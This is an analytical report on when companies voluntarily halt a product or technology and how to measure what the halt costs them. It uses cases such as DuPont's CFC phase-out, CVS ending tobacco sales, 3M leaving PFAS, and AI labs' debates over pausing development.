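# When companies voluntarily halt a product or technology, and what makes the halt affordable

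## What counts as a voluntary halt, and the claim to be tested

A voluntary halt is a company's decision to stop making, selling or developing something that no law or court order yet obliges it to stop. The halted line, meaning whatever the company gives up, may be a product, a contract, a group of customers or a research programme. Four cases dominate discussion. In March 1988 the American chemical company DuPont said it would end its production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer. In October 1999 Monsanto, a leading maker of genetically modified crops, pledged not to commercialise seed whose harvest would be sterile. In June 2018 Google told its staff it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage. In June 2020 IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, while Amazon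 and Microsoft closed theirs to American police forces.

An optimist can take these cases as evidence that companies can hold back. A sceptic will reply that companies hold back only when it costs them almost nothing, and that each of these firms gave up only a small part of its business. Whether the sceptic is right depends partly on what counts as a halt.

### Bans, recalls and discontinued products

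A legal ban stops every seller in a market at once, so no rival picks up the lost sales. When one company halts alone, its customers can buy from rivals instead. A firm may therefore lobby for a ban on a product that it would not stop selling on its own.

Safety recalls look more like voluntary halts, since companies often begin them without an order. Johnson & Johnson withdrew Tylenol capsules across the United States in October 1982, after someone laced bottles in the Chicago area with cyanide, and was selling the capsules again in tamper-resistant packs before the end of the year. The company was protecting its painkiller business and intended to stay in it. In a halt, a company forgoes sales that it could make with its existing product. Some cases fall between a recall and a halt. An AI developer that promised to stop training new models until its safeguards had caught up would intend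 to return to the same business, as in a recall, but it would be holding back a product that had not yet failed.

Taken literally, the definition also covers products that companies drop because nobody wants them. Kodak retired Kodachrome film in 2009 because photographers had largely stopped buying it, not out of restraint. To count as voluntary, a halt must therefore also respond to an objection other than poor sales, such as that the product is dangerous or that a customer will misuse it. The company need not share the objection or have good motives. But objections sometimes arise just as a product is failing, which gives managers a respectable reason to drop something they would have dropped anyway. This will happen most often with small, weak product lines, so any collection of halts is somewhat biased towards the sceptic's conclusion.

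### Four forms

How a company halts affects how easily it can go back. Ending production, as DuPont pledged to do, is the most drastic way. Once a company has shut a plant and let its operators go, resuming takes money and time.

Monsanto declined to bring a product to market. A company that does this has no existing customers or sales to lose. It can keep its patents and know-how, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the work has really stopped. Google let a contract lapse, delivering what it had already promised and then not renewing. A company that does this gives up the renewal and any larger contracts the buyer might have awarded afterwards, but it can still bid for similar work a few years later.

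Amazon and Microsoft refused to sell to one class of buyer. A company that does this still sells the product to everyone else and keeps the technology, the engineers and most of the revenue. It has to define the class, for example by deciding whether a border agency or a reseller that supplies police counts as a police force, and it can quietly narrow the definition if it wants the business back.

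None of these forms has to be permanent. Amazon set a one-year term at the start. Other companies make a conditional commitment, a promise to stop if a stated event occurs or to stay stopped until it does. A return to the business, whether open or quiet, is a reversal.

### How voluntary is voluntary?

Because of the word "yet", the definition includes companies that stop because they expect a law to require it. Such companies may gain by moving early. Pre-emption usually means acting ahead of an expected law in order to soften, shape or delay it, or to profit from it. Voluntariness is therefore a matter of degree, and a workable way to judge it is to ask what would have happened in the next two years if the company had done nothing.

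Suppose a manufacturer stops selling a solvent in March, and a ban that legislators have already passed takes effect in June. The company would have had to stop three months later, so the halt meets the definition but is almost no evidence of restraint. Suppose instead that a bill is pending with an even chance of passing. The company has then given up something real, but only about half of what it appears to have given up, because it might have lost the sales anyway. If no bill exists, and engineers are threatening to resign and a large customer is threatening to leave, the halt is voluntary in the full legal sense, but the company may still have been choosing the smaller of two losses. The purest case is a company that could have continued for two years with no penalty, and such cases seem to be rare.

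Two years is a rough choice. It is long enough to cover a law already in draft or a contract near its renewal date, and short enough that letters, forecasts and press reports from the time still show what people expected. Those expectations are the right evidence, because the managers who made the decision could not see what would happen later.

### The claim, strong and weak

The strong form of the sceptic's claim is that companies halt only peripheral lines. A line is peripheral if its revenue share, profit share and expected growth are all small. Revenue share is the line's sales divided by the company's total sales in the same year, and expected growth is the future sales the company could reasonably hope for. A product still in development has no revenue, however promising it is, so if revenue were the only criterion, every abandoned research programme would count as evidence for the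 claim.

One clear case of a company giving up a line that was large in any of the three respects would refute the strong form, if the two-year test shows that the company could have kept most of the business. Such a case might also suggest a better theory. If the company had another product ready to sell to the same customers, losing the line would have cost it little, and the net cost of the halt, rather than the size of the line, would explain the decision.

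The weak form says that companies halt peripheral lines more readily than central ones. It is much harder to refute, because a list of halts doesn't show the rate at which companies halt each kind of line. Suppose campaigners press companies over 80 small product lines and 20 large ones, and the companies drop 20 of the small lines and 5 of the large ones. Four in five halts then involve a small line, which seems to support the weak form strongly, but the companies dropped a quarter of the lines in each group. Refuting the weak form would require real figures like these, covering the lines that companies kept under pressure as well as those they dropped. Such evidence is thin because companies announce their halts, while refusals often leave no record beyond an unanswered letter.

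Some version of the weak form is almost certainly true, because companies do most things more readily when those things cost less. The interesting question is how sharply companies' willingness to halt falls as the cost rises, and whether it ever reaches zero.

### Where the question comes from

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down, as though restraint would be unheard of. She listed valuable technologies that people had slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, among them nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning and a good deal of medical research, and guessed that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought". Her list is good evidence that societies can restrain technology, but weaker evidence that companies can, because governments or ethics boards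 did much of the stopping. American regulators, for example, barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. The closest example to a voluntary halt is the moratorium that early recombinant-DNA researchers organised among themselves, but they were scientists, not firms with a product to sell.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, took the opposing view in *The future of AI is already written*. They argued that a society can easily restrain a technology when something else does the job about as well for nearly the same price. Countries that turned away from nuclear power still had coal, gas and hydroelectricity. Nuclear weapons had no close substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. In their view, attempts to prevent a technology fail whenever it offers quick and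 overwhelming advantages.

The strong form of the claim about companies resembles this argument on a smaller scale, but the two differ in who needs the alternative. When a country replaces reactors with gas turbines, its households still have electricity, but the reactor builder loses its market. A company deciding whether to halt needs a substitute that it can earn money from itself.

Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, argued in *Technocalvinism* that the Mechanize position is unfalsifiable, and his objection applies at both scales. If people forgo a technology, the position's defenders can always conclude that its advantage was not decisive after all, so they end up judging a technology's importance by whether it arrived. "Peripheral" can be misused in the same way, because once a company has dropped a line and survived, it is easy to say that the line never mattered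 much. Fixing the three measures with figures and forecasts that date from before the halt guards against this.

Since then the argument has moved inside the AI companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had committed in its safety policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, which it describes as a collective action problem. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This explanation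 for the lack of restraint rests on what rivals would do, not on size.

OpenAI took a related position in June, saying that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). By September, the four biggest labs had all endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The leading AI start-ups could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but their proposals depended on collaboration and, to an extent, on regulation (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

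*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause that starts with a single lab, which stops its capability research, moves those staff to safety and product work, and resumes if the others do not follow. The halted line would be research, which brings in no revenue but may have higher expected growth than anything else the company has. A test based on current sales would wrongly class it as peripheral.

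### What earlier collections cover

The most systematic attempt to gather precedents is the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* from AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay. It looks for cases in which an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. This is narrower than a voluntary halt, because it requires a particular kind of motive and excludes halts in which the company gave up little. Such a collection could supply counterexamples to the strong form of the claim, but it could not show how often companies give up small things.

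AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last updated in October 2023, contains three cases that the group has investigated:

- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention in the climate to limit warming. The group puts the value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back the experiments that would have to come first.
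- Nuclear power, which some countries have rejected or restricted at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. For COVID-19 the group estimates the loss from not running them early at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives.

CFCs appear further down, in a list of plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

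Of the three cases, only the challenge trials centrally involve companies, and they do poorly on the two-year test. The review boards that approve medical research were an obstacle, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, it would have lost its standing in the profession and possibly been unable to continue as a company. Pfizer therefore gave up little by not running the trials. The same essay says the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it is hard to tell who could have captured the value. An earlier vaccine would have saved many lives but might not have earned its maker more money. This is easier to judge in company cases, because a firm's accounts usually show who was earning the money and roughly how much.

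Matthijs Maas, who works on AI law and governance, defines restraint more broadly in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), as a decision to withhold indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. His examples include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, the radiological "death dust" weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb. He thinks such lists undercount, because a technology that nobody built leaves few traces, and where traces survive, people tend to assume that it would never have worked. Lists of company halts probably undercount too, since a firm that shelves a project in private has little reason to disclose it.

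Private business plays only a small part in his survey. For centuries, investors in England did not build mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. American electric cars lost their early share of the market when buyers came to prefer petrol engines. Neither is a voluntary halt, because the sawmill investors thought they were obeying the law and electric cars declined for ordinary commercial reasons.

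Maas is also cautious about applying the lesson to AI. The technologies that states gave up voluntarily tended to have long development paths, uncertain payoffs and no profitable uses along the way. Often a single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. He finds these features absent or weaker in AI. Profit along the way matters particularly for companies, because they lose money when they stop selling a working product, whereas a state saves money by cancelling a half-built weapon. Later work has also focused on governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concentrates on what the United States government could do, though it concedes that American companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI.

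## How to measure what a halt costs

Press reports usually describe a halt by its share of revenue, because companies publish their total sales but seldom their profit on a single product. That share can be a poor guide to cost. In February 2014 the American drugstore chain CVS announced that it would stop selling tobacco by October, and it expected to lose about $2 billion in sales a year. HuffPost reported that analysts were forecasting 2014 revenue of $132.9 billion and a profit of $4.47 a share, so the lost sales were 1.5 per cent of revenue. CVS also expected its profit to fall by about 17 cents a share in a full year, according to The Shelby Report's *CVS to stop selling tobacco products at all locations* (2014). That is 3.8 per cent of the forecast profit, two and a half times the revenue share.

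### Why revenue share misleads

A product's share of profit differs from its share of revenue when its margin differs from the company's average. CVS drew most of its revenue from running prescription drug plans for employers and insurers, as Medical Xpress (2014) explained. That business has thin margins, so it adds far more to the company's sales than to its profit, and revenue share can understate how much profit CVS's other products bring in. Revenue share can also overstate what a halt costs. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reports that the two newest Anthropic models, which the US government forced the company to withdraw in June 2026, were expensive to run, and that AI labs typically subsidise their most powerful models at first. A company that drops such a product may lose sales but save money for a while.

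How large a loss looks also depends on the total it is measured against. CVS's shops brought in less than half of its revenue, so tobacco made up roughly 3 per cent of their sales, twice its share of the whole company's. The company total is the right one for judging whether a firm can afford a loss. The division's total is better for predicting who will fight the decision, since a division head answers for the division's results. A spokesman can pick whichever figure suits the audience, so comparisons between cases should use the same total throughout. This report uses the company total.

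A halt may reduce sales of products the company keeps. Chain Store Age reported that CVS's $2 billion in lost sales combined about $1.5 billion of tobacco with $500 million of other goods that smokers bought. A quarter of the lost sales came from products CVS was still willing to sell.

Current sales and profit also leave out expected growth. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 at an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. That is an annual rate of about $67 billion in sales and $7.4 billion in operating profit. The Associated Press put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, more than 230 times that profit. CVS shares in 2014 cost about 15 times expected earnings. Almost all of Anthropic's market value therefore reflected expected growth.

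Counting sunk investment, money already spent that a company cannot recover, tends to exaggerate the cost of a halt. In December 2022 the American manufacturer 3M said it would stop making PFAS, a family of persistent chemicals, by the end of 2025. The line sold about $1.3 billion a year, and 3M (2022) expected exit charges of $1.3 billion to $2.3 billion. But 70 to 80 per cent of those charges were non-cash, mostly write-downs of plants that 3M had paid for long before. The cash cost would be only about $0.3 billion to $0.7 billion. Adding the write-downs to the lost profit would count the plants twice, because a plant is worth the profit it can still earn.

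### A formula for net cost

The net cost of a halt is the profit given up, minus the profit from replacements, minus the losses the halt avoids. Spread over future years, it is:

Net cost = Σ (Lₜ − Sₜ − Aₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here t is the number of years after the halt, L is the profit lost, S is the profit from substitutes, A is the losses avoided and r is the discount rate. A negative result means the company gains by halting.

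L is the after-tax cash profit the company would have made by carrying on, including profit on other products that sell alongside the halted line. It also includes cash exit costs such as severance pay. If a ban may be coming, L counts each year's profit multiplied by the chance that the product would still have been legal. Annual reports and press releases often give a line's sales, though published figures can conflict even for a single contract, as they do for Project Maven. Margins are harder to find, but an outsider can estimate them from a division's accounts, the accounts of a rival that sells little else, or analysts' forecasts from before the announcement. 3M disclosed a margin of about 16 per cent before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which implies roughly $208 million a year. That is an upper limit on the annual cash profit at current sales, since 3M would also have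 had to pay tax and replace worn-out equipment.

S covers only the profit that the company earns because it halted. CVS said it had identified other opportunities that would offset the lost profit, but if it would have pursued them anyway, they don't reduce the cost of ending tobacco sales. Factory plans, price lists and forecasts of demand for the replacement can help estimate S. The estimate has to leave out customers who would buy the old product from rivals instead of switching to a more expensive substitute.

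A is the hardest term, because it consists of losses that might have happened:

- Liability. Notes to a company's accounts describe pending lawsuits, and settlements by other firms give a rough price. Only harm from future sales counts, because a company still owes for what it has already sold. 3M finished leaving PFAS manufacturing at the end of 2025 but continues to treat contaminated water at its former production sites, according to 3M's *Operations and innovation*.
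- Boycotts. Cancelled contracts and the sales of firms that faced similar campaigns give some idea of the loss.
- Departing staff. Petitions and resignations suggest how many would leave, and recruiters' fees and salaries suggest what it would cost to replace them.
- Harsher law. The relevant loss is the chance of a stricter law times the cost it would impose on the rest of the business. Draft bills and regulators' impact assessments help with both.

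3M's results show how far L and A can differ in size. For the third quarter of 2024, 3M (2025) listed a cost of 4 cents a share from manufactured PFAS products, which it was closing down, and 51 cents from significant litigation. The litigation figure includes cases unrelated to PFAS, so it cannot serve as the A term as it stands. Even so, an analyst who looked only at the line's earnings would have missed the larger concern.

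A can also be negative, because a refusal may cause losses. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government then told its agencies to stop using them. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But according to Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*, most of the company's fights with the White House had improved its reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire. Public records show the direction of both effects but not their size.

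The formula measures cost to the company, which can differ greatly from the cost to everyone else. Suppose a product has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but a company worth $50 billion cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million a year. If the possible damage were larger, that limit would stay the same, and the company's calculation would include a smaller share of the harm. Nolan also reported Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

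The discount rate reflects that later money is worth less than money now, especially when it is uncertain. At 8 per cent, a profit of $108 million next year is worth $100 million today. The rate usually comes from analysts' estimates of a company's cost of capital.

### Two halts with the same revenue share

An invented company with $30 billion in sales and $3 billion in profit after tax is considering dropping a product line with sales of $600 million, or 2 per cent of the total. We assume that the line would have lasted ten more years with flat sales, that stopping it would avoid $10 million a year in expected legal costs, and that the discount rate is 8 per cent. At that rate, $1 a year for ten years is worth $6.71 today.

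In the first version, the line earns a margin of 5 per cent, or $30 million a year. The company has a more expensive substitute that will be ready in three years, and most rivals are leaving the old product too, so customers will have to switch. From the fourth year, the substitute earns $60 million a year that the company would not otherwise have made.

In the second version, the line earns 40 per cent, or $240 million a year, and the company has nothing to replace it. The line's buyers also buy other goods that earn the company $20 million a year in profit, and they would take that business elsewhere.

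| | Low margin, substitute coming | High margin, no substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue share | 2% | 2% |
| Profit share | 1% | 8% |
| Profit lost on the line | $201m | $1,610m |
| Profit lost on other products | 0 | $134m |
| Profit from the substitute | $248m | 0 |
| Losses avoided | $67m | $67m |
| Net cost | −$114m (a gain) | $1,678m |

The last five rows are present values, rounded to the nearest million. The halted products account for the same share of revenue at both companies, but the first company makes money by halting and the second gives up more than half a year's profit.

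The gain in the first version depends heavily on how much the substitute earns. At $32 million a year instead of $60 million, the company would roughly break even. If rivals kept selling the old product and customers switched to them, the substitute might earn nothing, in which case the halt would cost $134 million.

Assumptions about profit growth and a possible ban change the second version just as much. If the line's profit had been growing by 10 per cent a year, the net cost would rise to about $2.5 billion. If there had been an even chance of a ban from the third year onwards, it would fall to about $1.06 billion. None of these changes would alter the 2 per cent.

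### Products not yet on sale

A company that abandons an unlaunched product gives up an expected value:

Value given up = probability of success × discounted profit if it succeeds − remaining development cost

The best data come from medicines, because drug developers announce their progress and regulators approve or reject the result. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2022) estimated drugs' value, chance of approval and development cost from how developers' share prices moved on such announcements. For all but the largest companies, an approved drug was worth $2.16 billion in future gross profit. A candidate just entering preclinical research, the laboratory stage before human trials, had a 6.6 per cent chance of approval, which lowers its expected value to about $142 million. Accounting for the years of waiting lowers that to $88 million, and subtracting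 $38 million of expected development cost leaves $50 million.

That development cost looks small because a company pays for the expensive late trials only if the drug survives the early ones. The valuation also excludes money already spent. A drug's value therefore rises as it advances, because the chance of failure shrinks and less spending remains. On the same estimates, a drug awaiting the regulator's decision has a 90 per cent chance of approval and is worth about $1.8 billion before the cost of the application. Giving it up then would cost more than thirty times as much as giving it up at the start, even though it has no sales at either stage.

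In *Wealth effect of drug withdrawals on firms and their competitors*, Ahmed, Gardella and Nanda (2002) found that shareholders lost more when a company withdrew a drug in advanced trials than when it withdrew one already on the market.

The $2.16 billion estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent interval from about $0.8 billion to $3.5 billion. The average for the largest companies is $20.8 billion, but Aryal and colleagues advise caution with that number, partly because investors may treat news of one drug as news about everything else in development. Few fields outside medicine have a large record of past successes and failures from which to estimate the probability of success, which must also include the chance that regulators allow the product and customers accept it. The price a buyer recently paid for the technology, or for the firm that owned it, may be the best public evidence of its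 value. A company that halts a product but keeps the patents gives up less than the full value.

### Reading the cost from share prices

An event study estimates how much shareholders thought a decision was worth, without measuring the separate terms. The researcher first estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market, typically over several months ending well before the announcement. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return that this relationship predicts. Suppose the shares usually move 1.2 per cent for each 1 per cent move in the market, and on the day of the announcement the market rises 1 per cent while the shares fall 1 per cent. The abnormal return is −2.2 per cent, a loss of about $990 million for a company worth $45 billion. Averaging abnormal returns over many companies cancels some of the effect of unrelated news.

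Aryal and colleagues applied a version of the method to 112 announcements between 2000 and 2019 that a company had dropped a drug in preclinical research. They subtracted the market's return from the company's over the three days starting with the announcement, and left out days on which the company announced anything else about its drugs. The shares fell by an average of 0.49 percentage points relative to the market, but the interval around that estimate included zero. Even with 112 cases, the study could not rule out that dropping a preclinical drug cost shareholders nothing on average.

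Other discontinuations have had larger effects. *Premature R&D alliance termination and shareholder returns* found an average abnormal return of −3.21 per cent across 116 announcements that a biopharmaceutical research partnership had ended early. *Stock price and systematic risk effects of discontinuation of corporate R&D programs* (Saad and Zantout, 2009) found that when companies discontinue research programmes, shares fall further at growth companies, small companies and those with little operating cash flow. This is consistent with investors pricing future growth.

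An event study cannot separate a halt's effect on the share price from the effect of what the halt reveals. Companies often drop a drug because it has failed, so the fall in share price combines the cost of stopping with the news that the drug didn't work. A company that halts a working product reveals something else, perhaps that its lawyers are more worried than investors had realised.

McWilliams and Siegel (1997), in *Event Studies in Management Research*, set out three conditions for trusting an event study. Markets must absorb news quickly, the event must come as a surprise, and nothing else important may happen to the company during the period measured. They tested the last condition on an earlier study of 39 companies that withdrew from South Africa, which is close to a voluntary halt. In that study, the shares ended up about 5.5 per cent lower over 41 trading days. When McWilliams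 and Siegel searched the *Wall Street Journal* for other news, they found 178 competing events, with at least one for every company, including the departure of Steve Jobs from Apple and Pepsi's response to New Coke. Over five days, the 29 companies with no competing news had an average abnormal return of +0.22 per cent, indistinguishable from zero.

Investors' expectations are just as troublesome, because campaigns and leaks often precede a halt. If investors already think a halt has a 60 per cent chance, the announcement moves the share price by only 40 per cent of the true cost. Aryal and colleagues could correct for this with drug approvals because they had estimated the chance of approval beforehand. Nobody has a comparable record for estimating the chance that a particular company will halt a particular product.

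The method can't reliably estimate the cost of a single small halt at a large company. The invented firm's $114 million gain would add about 0.25 per cent to a market value of $45 billion, well within an ordinary day's movement. Medical Xpress reported that CVS shares slipped 55 cents to $65.56 before the market opened on the morning of its tobacco announcement. At CVS's price-earnings ratio at the time, a permanent loss of 17 cents a share in annual earnings would have been worth about $2.50 a share. Perhaps investors believed CVS would make up most of the loss elsewhere, but a single pre-market price is weak evidence.

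Private companies have no share price, so FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) used forecasts instead. It compared forecasts from before and after the American export order that took Anthropic's two models offline in June, some months before the company went public. The median forecast of Anthropic's market value 90 days after listing rose from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, which FutureSearch attributed to SpaceX's successful share sale. The low end of the range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered towards $720 billion after the government lifted the order. The order was not a voluntary halt, and a forecaster's model is less trustworthy than a market price, but the low end showed a cost that the median did not.

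## A replacement product in prospect: DuPont and CFCs

Two explanations fit DuPont's 1988 decision to stop making CFCs. The chemicals earned only about 2 per cent of the company's revenue, and DuPont expected to replace them with something more profitable. CFCs, which contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine, do not burn or corrode metal, are not poisonous, and were cheap to make. DuPont sold them as Freon for refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays, insulating foam and cleaning electronic circuits. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s.

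### A promise with a condition

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the air. In *Nature* in June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, proposed that the gases drift up to the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which would cause skin cancers and could damage crops.

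DuPont attacked the theory that CFCs deplete ozone. A vice-president, Raymond McCarthy, told Congress that it was "purely speculative", according to *DuPont's Duplicity* (Moore, 1990), a hostile account of the company. But in a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975, quoted by Greenpeace (1997), DuPont said it was prepared to stop making any of these chemicals that "reputable evidence" showed to endanger health by depleting ozone. It had made the same promise in 1974, according to *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (2019).

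DuPont's conditional commitment did not specify what evidence would be reputable, who would judge it or how soon production would end. In practice DuPont was the judge, and AI companies' promises to pause have the same problem. According to NJIT's timeline of the dispute, *Additional Dates of Interest*, the National Academy of Sciences backed the Molina–Rowland hypothesis in September 1976 but advised the government to postpone regulation. Three years later DuPont was still saying that nobody had ever detected any ozone depletion.

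That was true, but measured damage was the wrong standard. The theory predicted a gradual loss, and CFCs stay in the air for decades, so a company that waits for measured damage will stop only after much more has become unavoidable. Linden (1993), in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, found that a DuPont scientist was still arguing in print as late as 1982 that CFCs did not last long in the atmosphere. The company's scientists later acknowledged to Linden that researchers had largely settled the question in the 1970s.

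### SC Johnson leaves CFC aerosols

The first large company to act on the theory was SC Johnson, which bought CFCs but did not make them. In June 1975 the family firm behind Johnson Wax, then the fifth-largest American maker of aerosols, announced that it would remove CFCs from its sprays. SC Johnson recalls that one industry executive urged it to wait for a longer study that would settle the science. By September its New Zealand company was removing CFCs from all but one product and reformulating that one. The company admitted that it had no conclusive evidence but had decided in the public interest not to wait for any, according to The Press' *Aerosol changes* (1975).

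The federal ban on CFC propellants came in 1978, so SC Johnson could legally have kept using them for more than two years after it stopped in most of the United States, and for longer in many other countries. It passes the two-year test better than DuPont does. The cost is harder to establish, because the firm is private and does not publish sales by product. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) examines how the ozone treaty affected research into replacements. It treats the early moves out of CFC aerosols in the 1970s as practically free, since a company could switch to a pump spray without inventing anything. That is not quite right for SC Johnson, which had to leave the aerosol business in several countries that required CFCs, according to SC Johnson (2007). Still, it kept selling polish and gave up only one way of dispensing it.

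SC Johnson's suppliers had no such option. Other large consumer-goods companies followed its lead, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that their decisions put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The halt therefore cost DuPont far more than it cost its customers. The 1978 ban made things worse because it applied only in the United States. European producers such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem went on selling CFCs for aerosols, and American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market. This left the industry with so much spare capacity that DuPont could not raise its prices, which stayed flat after inflation for more than a decade.

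### Research dropped, and a treaty supported

DuPont had begun looking for replacements in the mid-1970s and spent $15 million on them in the late 1970s, according to Linden. Its scientists identified several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Dugoua, drawing on the policy scholar Edward Parson's history of the ozone dispute, reports that manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs.

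In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending its limits on CFCs beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group of CFC makers and users, to resist the proposal. Ronald Reagan's election that year brought in officials who disliked new regulation. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from between 10 and 15 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. DuPont all but halted its research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, explained that substitutes could never have competed with CFCs because they cost more. That was probably correct for a single company, because a refrigerator maker had no reason to pay several times the price for a coolant that worked no better.

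DuPont also told scientists and officials that the CFC market was "mature". In 1984 the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone contradicted this in a talk at Columbia University, using figures from the EPA and the RAND Corporation, and a DuPont manager accused him of being irresponsible. Linden found that output rose by about 7 per cent a year after the recession of 1982. DuPont officials insisted that they had not foreseen the growth until 1986, and one pointed out that sales had looked flat between 1980 and 1983. The dispute makes it harder to judge whether CFCs were peripheral to DuPont's business. DuPont had the best data on expected growth, but it also had a reason to forecast low, because flat sales made regulation seem unnecessary.

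In 1985 British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, a far larger and faster loss than anyone had predicted. The following June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, reviewed the evidence and concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried. They recommended holding output at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. Steed also believed that strict American regulation would come unless the industry acted, because EPA officials were publicly arguing for an immediate cut of 85 per cent.

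DuPont announced its new position in September 1986 in a statement signed by Joseph Glas, the head of its Freon division. The company still saw no immediate danger from current emissions, but it could not identify a safe rate of growth and now thought it prudent to limit emissions worldwide. It insisted that only joint action by many countries would work. It estimated that alternatives could be on sale in volume in about five years, given incentives that neither the market nor regulators had yet provided.

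A year later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. It froze CFC production at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20 per cent by mid-1994 and by a further 30 per cent by mid-1999. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. DuPont had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years and the EPA had wanted ten, so the company supported a compromise that left half its production legal at the end of the century.

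### The refusal and the announcement

In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Heckert refused on 4 March, in a letter quoted in Greenpeace's paper *Du Pont*. He stood by the 1975 promise but argued that the evidence did not yet point to a need for dramatic cuts, and that no measurement showed how much CFCs had contributed to any change in ozone.

Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, published such measurements. Ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed advised DuPont's managers that production would have to fall almost to zero for the stratosphere to recover. The managers accepted this within days, and on 24 March the company announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

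The announcement had no firm timetable. A spokeswoman, Kathy Forte, said in April that DuPont expected to stop most production by the end of the century if it could develop non-toxic substitutes and a way to make them commercially, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. DuPont had earlier promised to stop if the evidence of harm was strong enough. Its new commitment depended on the substitutes instead, so it could have kept making CFCs without breaking its word if they had failed.

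It also mattered which chemicals DuPont counted as CFCs. Its pledge covered only "fully halogenated" compounds, those with no hydrogen, so it could end its CFC business and keep selling one of the most promising replacements. That compound contains hydrogen, breaks down lower in the atmosphere and destroys up to 95 per cent less ozone than the worst CFCs. The industry had called it CFC-22 for half a century, and DuPont used that name when it listed the compound among the alternatives in its 1986 statement. The distinction between HCFCs and CFCs had a real chemical basis, but Forte told Moore that the new name, HCFC-22, had first appeared publicly on 5 January 1988 and that the two names meant the same thing.

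### How much DuPont gave up

In March 1988 no American law required DuPont to end production. The EPA had proposed the Montreal cuts as domestic rules the previous December, and on that schedule the company faced no reduction until the 1990s. It could have continued for two years with no legal penalty, so the decision was a voluntary halt. But the two-year test makes the decision look like a bigger sacrifice than it was, because the promise concerned sales about a decade away. The protocol already required DuPont to give up half of those sales by 1999, and its chance of keeping the rest was shrinking. A Senate bill to cut production by 95 per cent by 1996 was pending that summer. In September the head of the EPA called for a complete phase-out, and in June 1990, 27 months after DuPont's decision, governments meeting in London agreed to end production by 2000.

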